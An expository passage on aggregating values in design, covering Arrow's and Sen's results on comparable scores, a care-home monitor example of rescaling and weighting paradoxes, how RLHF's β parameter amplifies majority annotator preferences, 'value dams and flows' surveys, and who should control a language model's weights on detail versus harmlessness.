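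The usual reply is that engineers have numerical scores, not just rankings, and that a weighted sum of scores on fixed, comparable scales meets all four conditions once the third refers to scores instead of ranks. This is correct, but comparability is a demanding requirement. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the theorem still applies to numerical scores if the zero and the unit of each scale are arbitrary and unrelated to those of the others. Somebody therefore has to justify treating a point of privacy as equal to one point of safety, or to any other fixed number of points.

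Physical measurements don't provide that justification. We can use a ruler to find that one cage has twice the floor area of another, but not that its hen is twice as well off or how much feeding space would make up for the difference.

Engineers often rescale each score so that the worst available design gets 0 and the best gets 1, but this brings back the original problem. Two monitors scoring (4,6) and (6,5) become (0,1) and (1,0), a tie under equal weights. Adding a third monitor that scores (5,0), worse than the second on both values, breaks the tie. The first monitor stays at (0,1), but the second becomes (1,0.83) and wins easily. Fixing the scales before looking at the designs avoids this, though the designer must then justify the scales.

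### Who sets the weights?

Residents don't always have to agree on the weights. If half of them give privacy a weight of 0.7 and the other half 0.3, the service can install A for the first half and C for the second, and everyone gets a weighted total of 6.6. The paper on societies does this by finding a separate policy for each group.

A tax system or a building's shared security cameras can't vary from person to person. Suppose the care service has to install the same monitor everywhere.

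| Monitor | Total for residents who favour privacy | Total for residents who favour safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Averaging the weights gives 0.5, at which A and C tie and B loses. Choosing A or C leaves half of the residents with a total of 3.4. If the service instead judges each monitor by the group it serves worst, it picks B, which is nobody's first choice. Neither method is neutral, because averaging the weights favours one way of settling a disagreement over another, and judging by the worst-served group assumes that the two groups' totals are comparable.

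RLHF can settle disagreements between annotators without anyone noticing. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a frank answer and 40% a cautious one. By the usual formula, a reward model that fits their judgements scores the frank answer 0.41 higher. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the best policy with β = 1 gives the frank answer 60% of the time, matching the annotators' split. This rises to 88% with β = 0.2 and 98% with β = 0.1. The developer may have chosen β only to keep training stable, but it also determines how much the minority's view counts.

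Designers can ask people directly, using a survey method that looks for "value dams", features that even a small group strongly opposes, and "value flows", features that many people want. On a platform for sharing code, users objected to a log of their searches but wanted to know how often others used their contributions, so the designers recorded how often people used the code but not who had searched for it. Designers can treat dams as limits and flows as objectives, which protects a minority in a way that averaging everyone's views would not.

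A design can be popular in surveys and still be wrong. A majority might accept cameras that intrude on a few residents who can't object. People's preferences have the strongest claim to decide between designs when all the remaining ones are acceptable and the ordinary reasons don't favour any of them. When fairness criteria can't all be met, even people who share the same values may disagree about which one to give up.

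There is a good case that who decides should depend on who is affected. For example, a news feed can either show users a wide range of opinions or favour posts they are likely to agree with. Users could make this choice for themselves if it mainly affects each of them, but if it affects how a whole society argues about politics, a public body has a better claim to decide than either the users or the company.

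The same reasoning suggests dividing control over a language model. How detailed its answers are matters mostly to the person reading them, so the user can reasonably set that weight. But if the user lowers the weight on harmlessness, the person who gets hurt may be someone else. A limit on harm therefore needs the agreement of people outside the conversation, and the company that trains the model can't agree on their behalf.
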